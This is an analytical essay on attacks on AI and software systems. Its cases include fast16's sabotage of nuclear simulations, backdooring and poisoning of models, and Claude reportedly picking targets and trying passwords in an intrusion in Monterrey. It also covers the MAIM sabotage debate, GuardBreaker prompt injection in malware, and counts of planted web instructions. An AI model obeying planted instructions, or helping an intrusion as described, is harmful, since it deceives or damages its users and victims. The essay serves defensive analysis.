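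Any damage is even harder to establish. Symantec found code for nine or ten builds of the simulation programs, which suggests that the attackers maintained fast16 for years and had some way of learning which build the engineers were using. They also seem to have added support for an older build after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the new software for their strange results and went back to the old one. If so, fast16 was affecting their results, but they had noticed that something was wrong.

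It is unclear whether the false results made the engineers' designs look worse or better than they were. According to Zero Day, the engineers would have seen too little pressure and concluded that a working design had failed. But when Symantec tested the LS-DYNA routine, the lower pressure let the simulated uranium compress more than it really would, which could make a poor design look better. Symantec leaves both possibilities open. Albright doubts that the errors ever ended up in a real device, and expects that they mostly wasted the engineers' time and hurt their morale.

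SentinelLABS dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet. Zero Day disputes that gap because Stuxnet's makers were already at work in 2005. If the same governments were behind both, fast16 may have been part of the same campaign as Stuxnet.

### Why fast16 is closer to a model than Stuxnet is

Unlike Stuxnet, fast16 had no separate damage to hide, because changing the simulation's results was the whole attack. The engineers using LS-DYNA had no gauge to check, since they used the simulation to find out what would happen. An attack on the navy's sonar model would also need only to change the model's output.

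The density condition also works much like a backdoor trigger. The target supplies it, as the submarine supplies the sound in the sonar example, so any engineer who simulated a bomb would set it off. fast16 altered instructions in memory while leaving the file on disk unchanged, and Eclypsium's researchers later did the same with a model's weights.

An attacker would find it easier to make a second machine give the same wrong answer if the target were a model. An organisation often runs copies of the same model on many computers, so if the attacker has altered the original file, every copy makes the same mistake and comparing them doesn't reveal it. A different model, trained by someone else on other data, would be a much better check.

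The attackers behind fast16 could find the code in LS-DYNA that calculates pressure and multiply the result by a fraction. A sonar model has no such line to edit, so an attacker would have to change its behaviour through training, or by working out which weights to alter. Training can take less understanding of the subject than fast16 did, because it finds the weights automatically once the attacker has suitable examples. The attacker would still need to know which wrong answer would do harm and who might check it.

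### Is knowledge of the target what is scarce?

Writing fast16 required knowing how a nuclear bomb works, how engineers simulate one, and how particular versions of commercial programs did the arithmetic. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis written before Symantec's, argues that such an operation is almost impossible unless the attacker knows virtually every internal detail of the target. The analysis also shows how much a specialist could add. It points out the number 19.0 in fast16's settings and asks whether anyone recognizes it. The number matches the normal density of uranium.

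Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* generalizes this point, arguing that many people want to wreck a plant but few have spent the years in an industry needed to learn how. Much of its evidence comes from Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review of roughly forty incidents. Most involved phishing, spyware or ransomware, and only a handful reached any machinery. Kaspersky ICS CERT calls many of the attempts on industrial equipment "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

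One attack in the review was an exception. In May 2026, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, engineers went to an Israeli food producer where temperatures were rising. An intruder had got in with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update. According to Help Net Security, the intruder then switched two sets of valves to manual and fixed them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The replacement compressors didn't match the originals, so the engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, blames a group called Cyber Isnaad Front, which it says the Iranian state directs.

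Sending a command to a valve is easy, but the attackers also had to know which valves would send liquid into a compressor and that the liquid would destroy it. Kaspersky ICS CERT was surprised by how well they understood industrial refrigeration and its safety weaknesses.

ZionSiphon, malware written to sabotage Israeli water-treatment and desalination plants, was far less well made. The security firm Darktrace analysed it, and Help Net Security summarises the findings. A mistake in ZionSiphon's check for the right kind of plant makes it delete itself instead of attacking. The function that should raise the chlorine and pressure only adds text to a settings file. Support for the communication protocols that industrial controllers use is partial or missing. The code that spreads it through USB sticks does work.

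The comparison between these two outcomes is better evidence that sabotage takes skill and patience in general than that engineering knowledge in particular is scarce. Help Net Security goes too far in attributing the whole difference to knowledge of the machinery. A programming mistake stopped ZionSiphon before anything else could, and a good programmer could have fixed it without knowing anything about water treatment. Its developers also knew roughly what they wanted to do to the plant. They may not have finished the malware, since Kaspersky ICS CERT calls the sample crude and not ready for use.

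The knowledge is also rarer in some fields than in others. A government that wants to know how to ruin a compressor can hire a refrigeration engineer. It would have much more trouble finding people who understand nuclear weapon design and can also reverse-engineer a commercial simulation program. So a lack of expertise may stop a small criminal group altogether, but it is only sometimes a serious obstacle for a state, which can usually pay for the experts it needs.

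Attackers can do harm without much knowledge. CTech quotes a specialist at Claroty, an Israeli company that protects industrial systems, who says that the groups attacking Israel still use simple methods and choose easy targets. In one case, someone broke into a supermarket's refrigeration system and the whole stock defrosted. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) mentions an incident in Taiwan that delayed four trains by 48 minutes, and compares it with the case of a Polish schoolboy who derailed trams. Scarce expertise helps to explain why hidden, precise sabotage is rare, but it doesn't prevent cruder attacks.

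### States also attack broadly

Expertise is presumably not the only thing that matters, since most of the attacks that investigators linked to Iran in 2026 were not careful operations. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that an attack in October hit more than 700 businesses in France, causing fires, shutting down cooling systems and spoiling food. It says others attribute the attack to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Over the summer, suspected Iranian hackers also attacked water-treatment systems and the refrigeration in American stores that serve military personnel. Ynet also cites a Wall Street Journal report that American authorities were investigating possible Iranian involvement in attacks on up to 50 merchant ships.

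Attackers have also gone after industrial controllers in the United States, as American agencies warned in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Help Net Security explains that they installed the manufacturer's configuration software on rented computers and used it to connect to controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, so they didn't need to find a flaw in the controllers. They copied project files and changed the numbers on the operators' screens. Stuxnet was impressive partly because it produced false readings, which these attackers managed with ordinary software.

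Such methods are attractive because so many controllers are reachable. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted over 235,000 automated requests to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries from people trying to read data from industrial equipment. Reading data does no damage by itself, but there were also attempts to change settings, all from one machine. Help Net Security's account doesn't identify the machine's owner.

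The French attack also suggests that expertise doesn't always lead to precision. An attacker who has learned to ruin one refrigeration system can use the same knowledge on every similar system. The attacks on the Israeli food plant and in France may be unrelated, but they show how a state could go from one target to hundreds without learning much more. fast16's developers couldn't do that, because hardly anyone besides their target simulates nuclear bombs. Learning to fool a widely used commercial model is closer to the refrigeration case, while learning about a single navy's sonar model is closer to fast16.

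### Does AI supply the missing knowledge?

Attackers have sought help from AI. According to Ynet, OpenAI blocked accounts in October 2024 after Iranian hackers used ChatGPT to learn about industrial equipment and develop attack code. The best-documented attempt to go further took place in Monterrey, Mexico.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. The security firm Gambit found that the attacker had used Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. The industrial security firm Dragos examined the intrusion at one of the victims, Monterrey's water utility. According to Help Net Security's report on the Dragos findings, the attacker had Claude write a 17,000-line program for working inside the network, and Claude kept revising it as the attacker reported what had worked.

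The attacker was looking for data to steal and didn't know that the network led to industrial equipment. Claude picked the gateway to that equipment as a valuable target. When the attacker told Claude to break in, it tried common passwords on many accounts. None worked because the utility had chosen decent passwords. Dragos found no sign that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

Help Net Security thinks that by recognising the gateway, the model supplied exactly the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. But recognising a gateway takes much less knowledge than sabotaging the equipment behind it. The attacker in Monterrey never got far enough to need knowledge of pumps or chlorine, so the case can't show whether Claude had it. It does show that AI can help an attacker notice a target they would otherwise have missed. On a company's network, the same ability could pick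 out the server that holds a model's weights or the folder of labelled training data.

The strongest claim about engineering knowledge comes from Claroty, whose researchers, according to Ynet, used AI to reproduce about six months of work on industrial cooling systems in 28 minutes, with modest computing power. If six months means about 1,000 working hours, that is roughly 2,000 times faster. Even if that figure is a hundred times too high, the work would have taken AI about two days.

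However, Claroty's researchers already knew what they were looking for and could tell when the AI had found it. An attacker starting from nothing wouldn't know which questions to ask, or which of several confidently worded answers to believe. If Claroty had published any of the original work, the AI may have learned from it. Claroty also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells protection against this kind of attack. The result makes it quite likely that AI can shorten research into widely used equipment, but it is weak evidence about secret systems with no published research.

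Claroty says the recent attacks hit systems of the same type. An Israeli specialist told NPR he thought AI had helped the attackers understand those systems quickly. Ynet reports signs that CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, has built AI models into its attack infrastructure. Researchers think the group was behind two recent waves of attacks in Europe, either directly or through others. They found possible links between the group's tools and servers running Claude, but nobody has shown that Claude was used in the attacks.

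There is better evidence that AI helps with ordinary hacking. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes an intrusion in September 2026. On the first day, the attackers typed their commands by hand and made mistakes, and security software stopped every program they tried to run. The next day they submitted long, error-free scripts, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within minutes they were collecting passwords and moving to other computers. Symantec had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September. The rise may partly be due to investigators getting better at recognising AI-written commands, but the retailer's case is hard to explain without some help from AI.

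The UK AI Security Institute tests a related ability with a simulated network attack of 32 steps. An AI that does well on it can probably do much of the work of moving between computers, which would make another model's weights or training data easier to reach. But success in a simulation is weaker evidence than success against a network whose owners are fighting back. The test also doesn't measure whether the AI could plant a hidden error in someone else's model without its users noticing. In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so an attack may have neither a state nor a criminal behind it.

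The analysis of fast16 is a test of how much AI can add. AI helped two stuck experts a great deal, but they still needed people who knew about nuclear weapons. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the sample in 2019, and he and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, failed for years to work out what it did. Zero Day reports that they then turned to AI and concluded that fast16 was corrupting high-precision calculations. They had three candidate programs and guessed that the target was nuclear simulation, but couldn't confirm it. Symantec then worked out the trigger conditions with help from nuclear specialists at Albright's institute.

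Much of the general method for sabotaging a model is public, because researchers publish their experiments with backdoors and poisoned data, and AI can help a newcomer follow them. Practice is also cheaper than it was for Stuxnet's makers, since practising on a stolen copy of a model takes computers but no uranium gas. The facts about the target are harder to get. A chatbot is unlikely to have information on which recordings a navy uses to train its sonar model or how often it replaces the model, so the attacker would have to steal it. AI can make the theft cheaper and can sort through the stolen documents far faster than a person.

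AI helps less with getting feedback. In Monterrey, Claude could revise its program because the attacker saw straight away whether a command had worked. Someone who plants a hidden error in a sonar model gets no such feedback. Whoever built fast16 seems to have needed continuing intelligence just to know which version of the software the engineers were running. An AI agent could stay inside the victim's network and watch for software changes, but the longer it stayed, the more chances the victim would have to find it.

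## What would a state gain from attacking an AI system, and what have states already done?

A state that can hire the right experts still needs a reason to attack a model, because there is often an easier way to get the same result. Models have become more tempting targets since armed forces began using commercial ones. The American military gives its staff commercial models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to give all three million of its military and civilian staff access to America's leading models at every classification level, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

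The U.S. military already uses commercial AI models in war. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that Claude sifted satellite and intercept data during the war with Iran and flagged possible targets for commanders. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirm that the military used Claude in the attack and kept using it after the government announced a ban. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, a foreign intelligence service can buy a subscription to the public version and rehearse much of an attack there, though it would not see the military's own data.

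### Hiding from target recognition

Armies use trained models to pick out vehicles, aircraft and missile launchers in pictures from drones and satellites. The American military set up Project Maven in 2017 to do this with drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. An enemy that can fool such a model may keep its launchers off the list of targets.

In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Strom (2021), a major in the US Marine Corps, gives a military reason to attack an AI system. Troops normally shoot at an enemy partly to make him keep his head down while they move. This won't work on a machine, which feels no fear, so Strom concludes that American forces should invest in ways to deceive an opponent's machine learning. The paper is a master's thesis, so it is evidence that officers were discussing such attacks by 2021, but not that anyone had adopted them.

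Evasion requires no access to the enemy's model, because an army controls what its own vehicles look like. The army may also be able to influence the training data. ExecutiveGov cites an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which the attacker manipulates how vehicles look in the pictures that train the model. An army could, for instance, keep its launchers under striped nets for years while foreign satellites photographed them, then take the nets off when a war began. A model that had learned to recognize the launchers by the stripes might then miss them. But the army would be guessing which pictures its enemy trained on, and the advantage might last only until the enemy noticed and retrained the model.

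Ordinary camouflage is usually a better choice than a pattern that fools models but not people, which is useful only if no person checks the picture. Nets, smoke and inflatable decoys are cheap, need no knowledge of the enemy's software, and fool both people and models.

Russia may have used car tyres to stop computer vision models from recognising its bombers. Satellite photographs from 2023 show tyres spread over the wings of Russian bombers at an air base far from the front in Ukraine. Some observers took the tyres for crude armour against drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Both explanations could be right. The tyres might also confuse missiles that find their targets by comparing the view with a stored picture, without a trained model. They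 are a plausible case of a state using evasion in war, but there is little public evidence of how well they worked.

### Distorting intelligence

One wrong answer from a chatbot nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Ynetnews summarised their findings in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI rewrite the finding as a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting, and sent it round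 the military.

Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. Nobody has alleged tampering. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

A state that could cause such mistakes on purpose might push two rivals into a fight or hide its own weapons shipments. Hiding a shipment would be much safer for the attacker. Officials checked the false alarm because they were about to act on it. If the chatbot had mistaken real weapons parts for farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off and probably nobody would have checked.

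An attacker could cause the mistake by tampering with the model, breaking into the secret databases or planting something in the public sources that the model reads. The public sources are by far the easiest to reach, because anyone can post a false shipping record. Text hidden in that record could also give the chatbot instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

However, intelligence services have been planting false documents for centuries, and a good forgery or a convincing double agent can fool a human analyst too. Tampering with the model is worth the extra trouble mainly when the attacker wants the same error every time the subject comes up, whatever documents the analyst supplies. According to Hindustan Times, intelligence experts say that different parts of the American government use different tools, with no common standard for checking the results. An attack on one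 tool might therefore mislead only some analysts, though the lack of a standard makes it easier to get a false answer through.

### Slowing a rival's AI programme

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect powerful states to sabotage each other's AI projects, or at least threaten to. They think a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even make their nuclear forces useless. The rivals could not safely rely on promises of restraint. A small lead might also grow very quickly once AI systems could do AI research without people, a process the three writers call an intelligence recursion.

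A country that saw a rival getting close would therefore try to stop it. It might first secretly interfere with training, then launch open cyberattacks and finally strike data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and hope the threat would discourage countries from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that such sabotage is feasible because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and most laboratories have poor security.

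Bombing a data centre doesn't make a model give wrong answers, so most of these measures are not attacks on a machine-learning system. Secretly corrupting a training run would be one, because the developer would end up with a worse model. But an attack can't deter a rival that never notices it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible, but the victim does have to know that sabotage is a danger.

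Critics doubt that states could see enough of a rival's AI work to know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies can look for chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to spot, so a state could easily miss a real breakthrough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing hardware than the leading American ones. Arnold also imagines the opposite error, in which the United States sees China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attacks.

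Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to respond. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but the false alarms Arnold describes still make sabotage more likely.

Another objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of such a response. Wildeford and Delaney also think that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, from which a rival could know when to act.

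Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work even when nobody has specified exactly what would bring retaliation, as with the American power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down. They also propose that states begin with milder sabotage as a warning. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a report on AI that can hack by itself, predicts that AI will make damaging attacks easier but that fear of escalation will probably still restrain states. That fear applies mostly to attacks the victim can recognise, so a government that wanted to slow its rival without starting a war would have a stronger reason to attack secretly, as at Natanz.

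Sabotage may also fail to change the rival's mind. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A country that gives up its programme loses the programme, and so does a country that carries on and suffers successful sabotage, so it may as well carry on. The argument is easier to judge with the cost of trying included. Let V be the value of superintelligence to the country, C the cost of the project and p the chance that sabotage stops it. The country will give up only if

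(1 − p) · V < C, which means p > 1 − C/V

If an AI project is worth a hundred times its cost to a country, sabotage must have more than a 99 percent chance of success to deter that country from pursuing it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone could be so confident, because the victim can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere.

The calculation leaves out any further punishment. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, notes that the threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* extend to targets unrelated to AI, which would give a state more to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats are useful even against a country determined to continue, because it has to spend money on protection and may choose less alarming research methods. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that states will be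 afraid to race.

Secretly corrupting a training run would also be difficult because developers watch the model's error as training proceeds and save copies along the way. If they notice a problem, they can go back to an earlier copy and lose perhaps a few days or weeks of training. The saboteur would have to keep the damage small enough to pass for bad engineering, probably for months. There is no public evidence that any state has done this.

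Easier ways to hold back a rival include restricting its supply of chips, as the United States has done to China, and stealing its finished model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and theft would also give China the model to use. The ease of theft is also a problem for MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage the projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less.

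### Influencing public chatbots

A government can influence what chatbots tell the public without breaking into any system. It can publish pages and wait for developers to collect them as training data, or for chatbots to find them in web searches. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, appears to be doing this. ExecutiveGov cites a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that describes a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots were citing sites associated with the network.

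Estimates of the effect differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that only about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and about 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. The references mostly appeared in answers to obscure questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attributed the references to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few other sources, and saw little sign of successful manipulation.

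The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference. NewsGuard picked stories it already knew the network was pushing, and some of its questions imitated a user who wanted to spread them. Its result is therefore a reasonable measure of what can go wrong, but a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see. The data-void explanation suggests that a few decent articles on a neglected subject would remove much of the effect, but it doesn't show that the network is harmless, since its owners may be filling the gaps deliberately.

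A chatbot that links to a page from the Pravda network has usually found it through a search, so these links are weak evidence that the network has changed what any model learned in training. Influence through search ends once better pages outrank the network's, whereas poisoned training data could affect a model for as long as the model stayed in use.

The benefit to Russia is hard to measure, because users may not believe the claims a chatbot repeats. But targeting chatbots adds very little cost, because the same pages can also serve as ordinary propaganda aimed at people.

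### Getting past an AI guard

States also encounter other people's models when they hack, because many organisations use machine learning to detect malware and intruders. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffman (2021) expects attackers to avoid the model if they can, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password. If they can't, they have to know how the model works.

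One of his examples is an antivirus product from Cylance. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they attached these sequences to 384 malicious files, the model classified 84 percent of the files as harmless. Cylance disputed that the trick worked universally and said it had quickly fixed the flaw.

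The researchers worked out how Cylance's model behaved partly from public information. A government's own defences are less exposed, and repeatedly testing them might alert the staff. Hoffman therefore thinks a state may need to break in long before a conflict, either to steal the training data or the model and work out an evasion at home, or to plant a backdoor while the developers are still building the system. If he is right, a state might already have planted a backdoor that will stay inactive until a war starts. The victim of a break-in would find it hard to tell spying from preparation for an attack, so an intrusion meant only to gather information could make a crisis worse. Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case and assumes that machine-learning defences will become good enough to matter.

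Attackers who don't mind making noise can manage with less preparation. Hoffman cites Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike, who considered a detector that catches 99 percent of attempts. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or more than 99 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody responds to the alarms. A spy trying to stay hidden in one ministry couldn't make 500 attempts, but a group sending malware to hundreds of offices could.

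The best-documented attempt by a Russia-aligned group to mislead a security model took very little preparation. ESET, a Slovak security company, found it in a script that the group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. The attackers had added a comment, text that the computer skips when it runs the script, asking for help to make a nuclear weapon. They apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker and describes it as a very simple attempt at prompt injection. It has not reported any case in which the technique fooled a scanner.

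UAC-0099 is a serious group, although this trick was crude. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, it usually attacks the transport and energy sectors and has passed confirmed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Help Net Security calls the attackers state hackers, but ESET says only that they are aligned with Russia, which leaves open whether the government gives them orders.

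The group probably didn't invent the technique. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) described a piece of spyware that began with fake instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons, for the same purpose. That description appeared in June, and Ukraine's computer emergency team published its advisory on the UAC-0099 attacks in July. The group could also disguise its code, which is the usual alternative, since the comment adds only a line of text.

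### The known cases compared with Stuxnet

The table compares the five features of Stuxnet with the three apparent attempts to mislead a model. It omits the Chinese ship because nobody has suggested that there was an attack.

| Case | Large resources | One chosen target | Selective trigger | Hidden effect | Corrupts how the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | No | No, any model that sees the plane | No | No, satellites can see the tyres | Probably, for some models |
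| Pravda network | Possibly, but spread over many sites | No, any chatbot that finds the pages | No | Partly, since users may not recognise the source | Sometimes, through search |
| GuardBreaker | No | One known victim, but the comment could affect many scanners | No | No, the comment is in plain text | Intended, with no reported success |

None of these attacks has a selective trigger, and their makers had little reason to want one. Russia loses nothing if the tyres also confuse another country's satellites, and a propagandist wants to reach every chatbot. A trigger is worth the extra effort when frequent failures would expose the attack, as they would with the sonar model or a chatbot that missed every weapons shipment. A state trying to slow a rival's AI programme would need secrecy but not necessarily a trigger, because it would want to make the whole model worse.

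## Who is attacking deployed AI systems now, and how well?

The comment UAC-0099 added to its script was a line of plain text, and most of the attacks on deployed AI systems that researchers have counted are about as simple. Nearly all are indirect prompt injections on web pages, which researchers can count because anyone can read the pages. Poisoned training data and altered weights are much harder to see from outside.

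### Instructions planted on web pages

Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. A simple search for suspicious phrases mostly turned up articles about prompt injection, so the researchers filtered in three stages. They first searched for well-known wordings such as "if you are an AI" to find candidate pages. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess what each passage was meant to do and whether it fit the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

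Many of the instructions were pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone of voice. Some site owners wanted assistants to add useful context when they summarised a page. Businesses asked to be recommended over their rivals, in one case in elaborate text that seemed to come from automated marketing software. Other owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some told the assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It also saw little use of the stronger methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

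Between November 2025 and February 2026, Google's detections of malicious instructions rose by 32 percent. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. At that rate, detections would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04), but three months is a short time from which to project a trend.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed all the matches, some of them in groups. Among 1.2 billion pages, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or about one in 87,000.

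Page counts can be misleading, because one owner can put the same line on every page of a site. One template, an instruction for the AI to write a story about a given subject, appeared on 1,463 pages on two hosts. If Google counted pages, a few sites like these could account for much of its 32 percent.

Khodayari and colleagues found further examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. More than half (8,894) were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce useless output such as random numbers. About a quarter (4,093) were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and about a fifth (3,096) to catch bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. About a tenth (1,521) promoted somebody or something, including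 48 that recommended a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some instructions had more than one aim.

Only some of these instructions are attacks, meaning that they try to make a model give a wrong answer. A line that tells the model to return random numbers counts, even if the site's owner only wants to keep away scrapers (programs that copy websites in bulk), but a notice that forbids AI companies to train on a page does not. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81 percent of the instructions on their own sites, and the main targets were scrapers and crawlers. The typical attacker in this sample is therefore probably an annoyed website owner, which makes most of these attacks opportunistic.

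Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of these pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained a planted instruction. That suggests slower growth than Google found, though the two figures are hard to compare. Google counted only malicious instructions, and Khodayari and colleagues would have missed pages whose owners removed an instruction before October 2025.

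### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They picked 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent.

When the researchers reduced a page to plain text, the models obeyed in 3.9 percent of runs, and the smallest models in 8 percent. When the models received the page's underlying code, they obeyed in only about 1 percent. The code often shows that a sentence is invisible to human readers, which is a good reason to distrust the sentence. But part of the improvement came from the code being so long that the models produced no usable summary in a fifth of those runs.

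The two models with private weights obeyed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6 percent, and pointed it out in a quarter of their runs. In six runs across all the models, the model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway.

At a 0.6 percent success rate, a thousand readings would produce about six successes if each reading were an independent chance. But if success depends mainly on the wording, a badly written instruction might fail all thousand times. The low rate reflects both the skill of the people who wrote the instructions and the resistance of the models, so a careful attacker who tested different wordings would probably do better.

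Khodayari and colleagues also did not test complete AI agents, which can take actions as well as write summaries. A silly summary may only amuse or annoy the user, but an agent with access to a bank account could lose the user's money. An agent's maker may require the user to approve each payment, which would make an attack harder, but an agent that reads many pages gives attackers more opportunities.

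### Attempts at fraud

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases in March 2026. Some are jokes or protests, such as a page with a request for the word "cabbage" five million times. The more serious cases include instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy a pair of running shoes, or delete its database. Another is a site that impersonates a well-known betting company and describes itself to AI systems as the only trustworthy source.

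The most elaborate case is a page advertising "military" glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the advertisement. The attempts disguised the same message in different ways, so the seller needed only one to work. This took more effort than almost anything else Google found, and the motive was plainly money.

Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in its heading but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system. The report is good evidence that a scammer tried to fool an AI reviewer, but no evidence that the attempt worked. Unit 42 also claims more broadly that attackers are now "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon. People are certainly trying, but the report does not identify anyone who lost money or data.

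Among the pages Unit 42 detected, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past content moderation (9.5 percent). Unauthorised payments made up 6.2 percent. (Unit 42's chart gives 5.5 percent for moderation, but the shares add up to nearly 100 only with the higher figure.)

These shares are very different from those in the academic study, where destructive commands made up about 1 percent. The findings on concealment also differ. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87 percent of instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor, while Unit 42 found 37.8 percent in plain view. Differences in how the data were collected probably explain much of this. Khodayari and colleagues started from a broad crawl of the web and included text that is sent with a page but never displayed by browsers. Unit 42 used its company's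 own detection data and doesn't say how many pages it examined or how it found them. Its percentages may reflect the pages a security company notices more than the web as a whole.

Forcepoint, another security company, found similar attempts. One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, and another steered AI agents towards a donation link on the payment service Stripe, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42's list also includes a PayPal payment and a Stripe donation. If the two companies found the same pages, there are fewer attempts at payment fraud than their reports suggest.

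Forcepoint thought that identical wording on different sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of the instructions, but they say their data doesn't show coordination. Site owners could easily have copied the wording from one another. Help Net Security notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

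Attackers also target the models that inspect code. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts containing attempts to mislead its AI code checker.

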